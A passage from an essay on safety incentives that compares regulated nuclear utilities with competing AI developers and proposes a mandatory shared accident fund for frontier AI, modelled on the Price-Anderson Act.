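The lack of competition probably mattered just as much. In the 1980s most American utilities were regional monopolies, and public officials set their prices. A utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless one. If we remove from the payoff table the $4 billion that a company can take from its rival, loosening the limit saves $2 billion but adds $3 billion in expected accident costs, so both companies will keep the limit even with no penalty for loosening it. Operators could also share what they learned about safety, since none of them was trying to take another's market.

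AI developers compete hard, as chemical companies do, but a single accident might hurt all of them, as in the nuclear industry. Amodei wants them to think like nuclear operators. In his September essay, he argued that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Government action could encourage that attitude. According to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. But developers don't have much reason to inspect one another if they expect to gain customers from a rival's accident.

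Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if damage from a nuclear reactor accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay. This gives each owner a financial stake in the others' safety. A similar fund for frontier AI would give each developer a direct reason to care whether its rivals keep their limits. A law would have to require developers to join, because the most reckless company would be the least likely to do so voluntarily.
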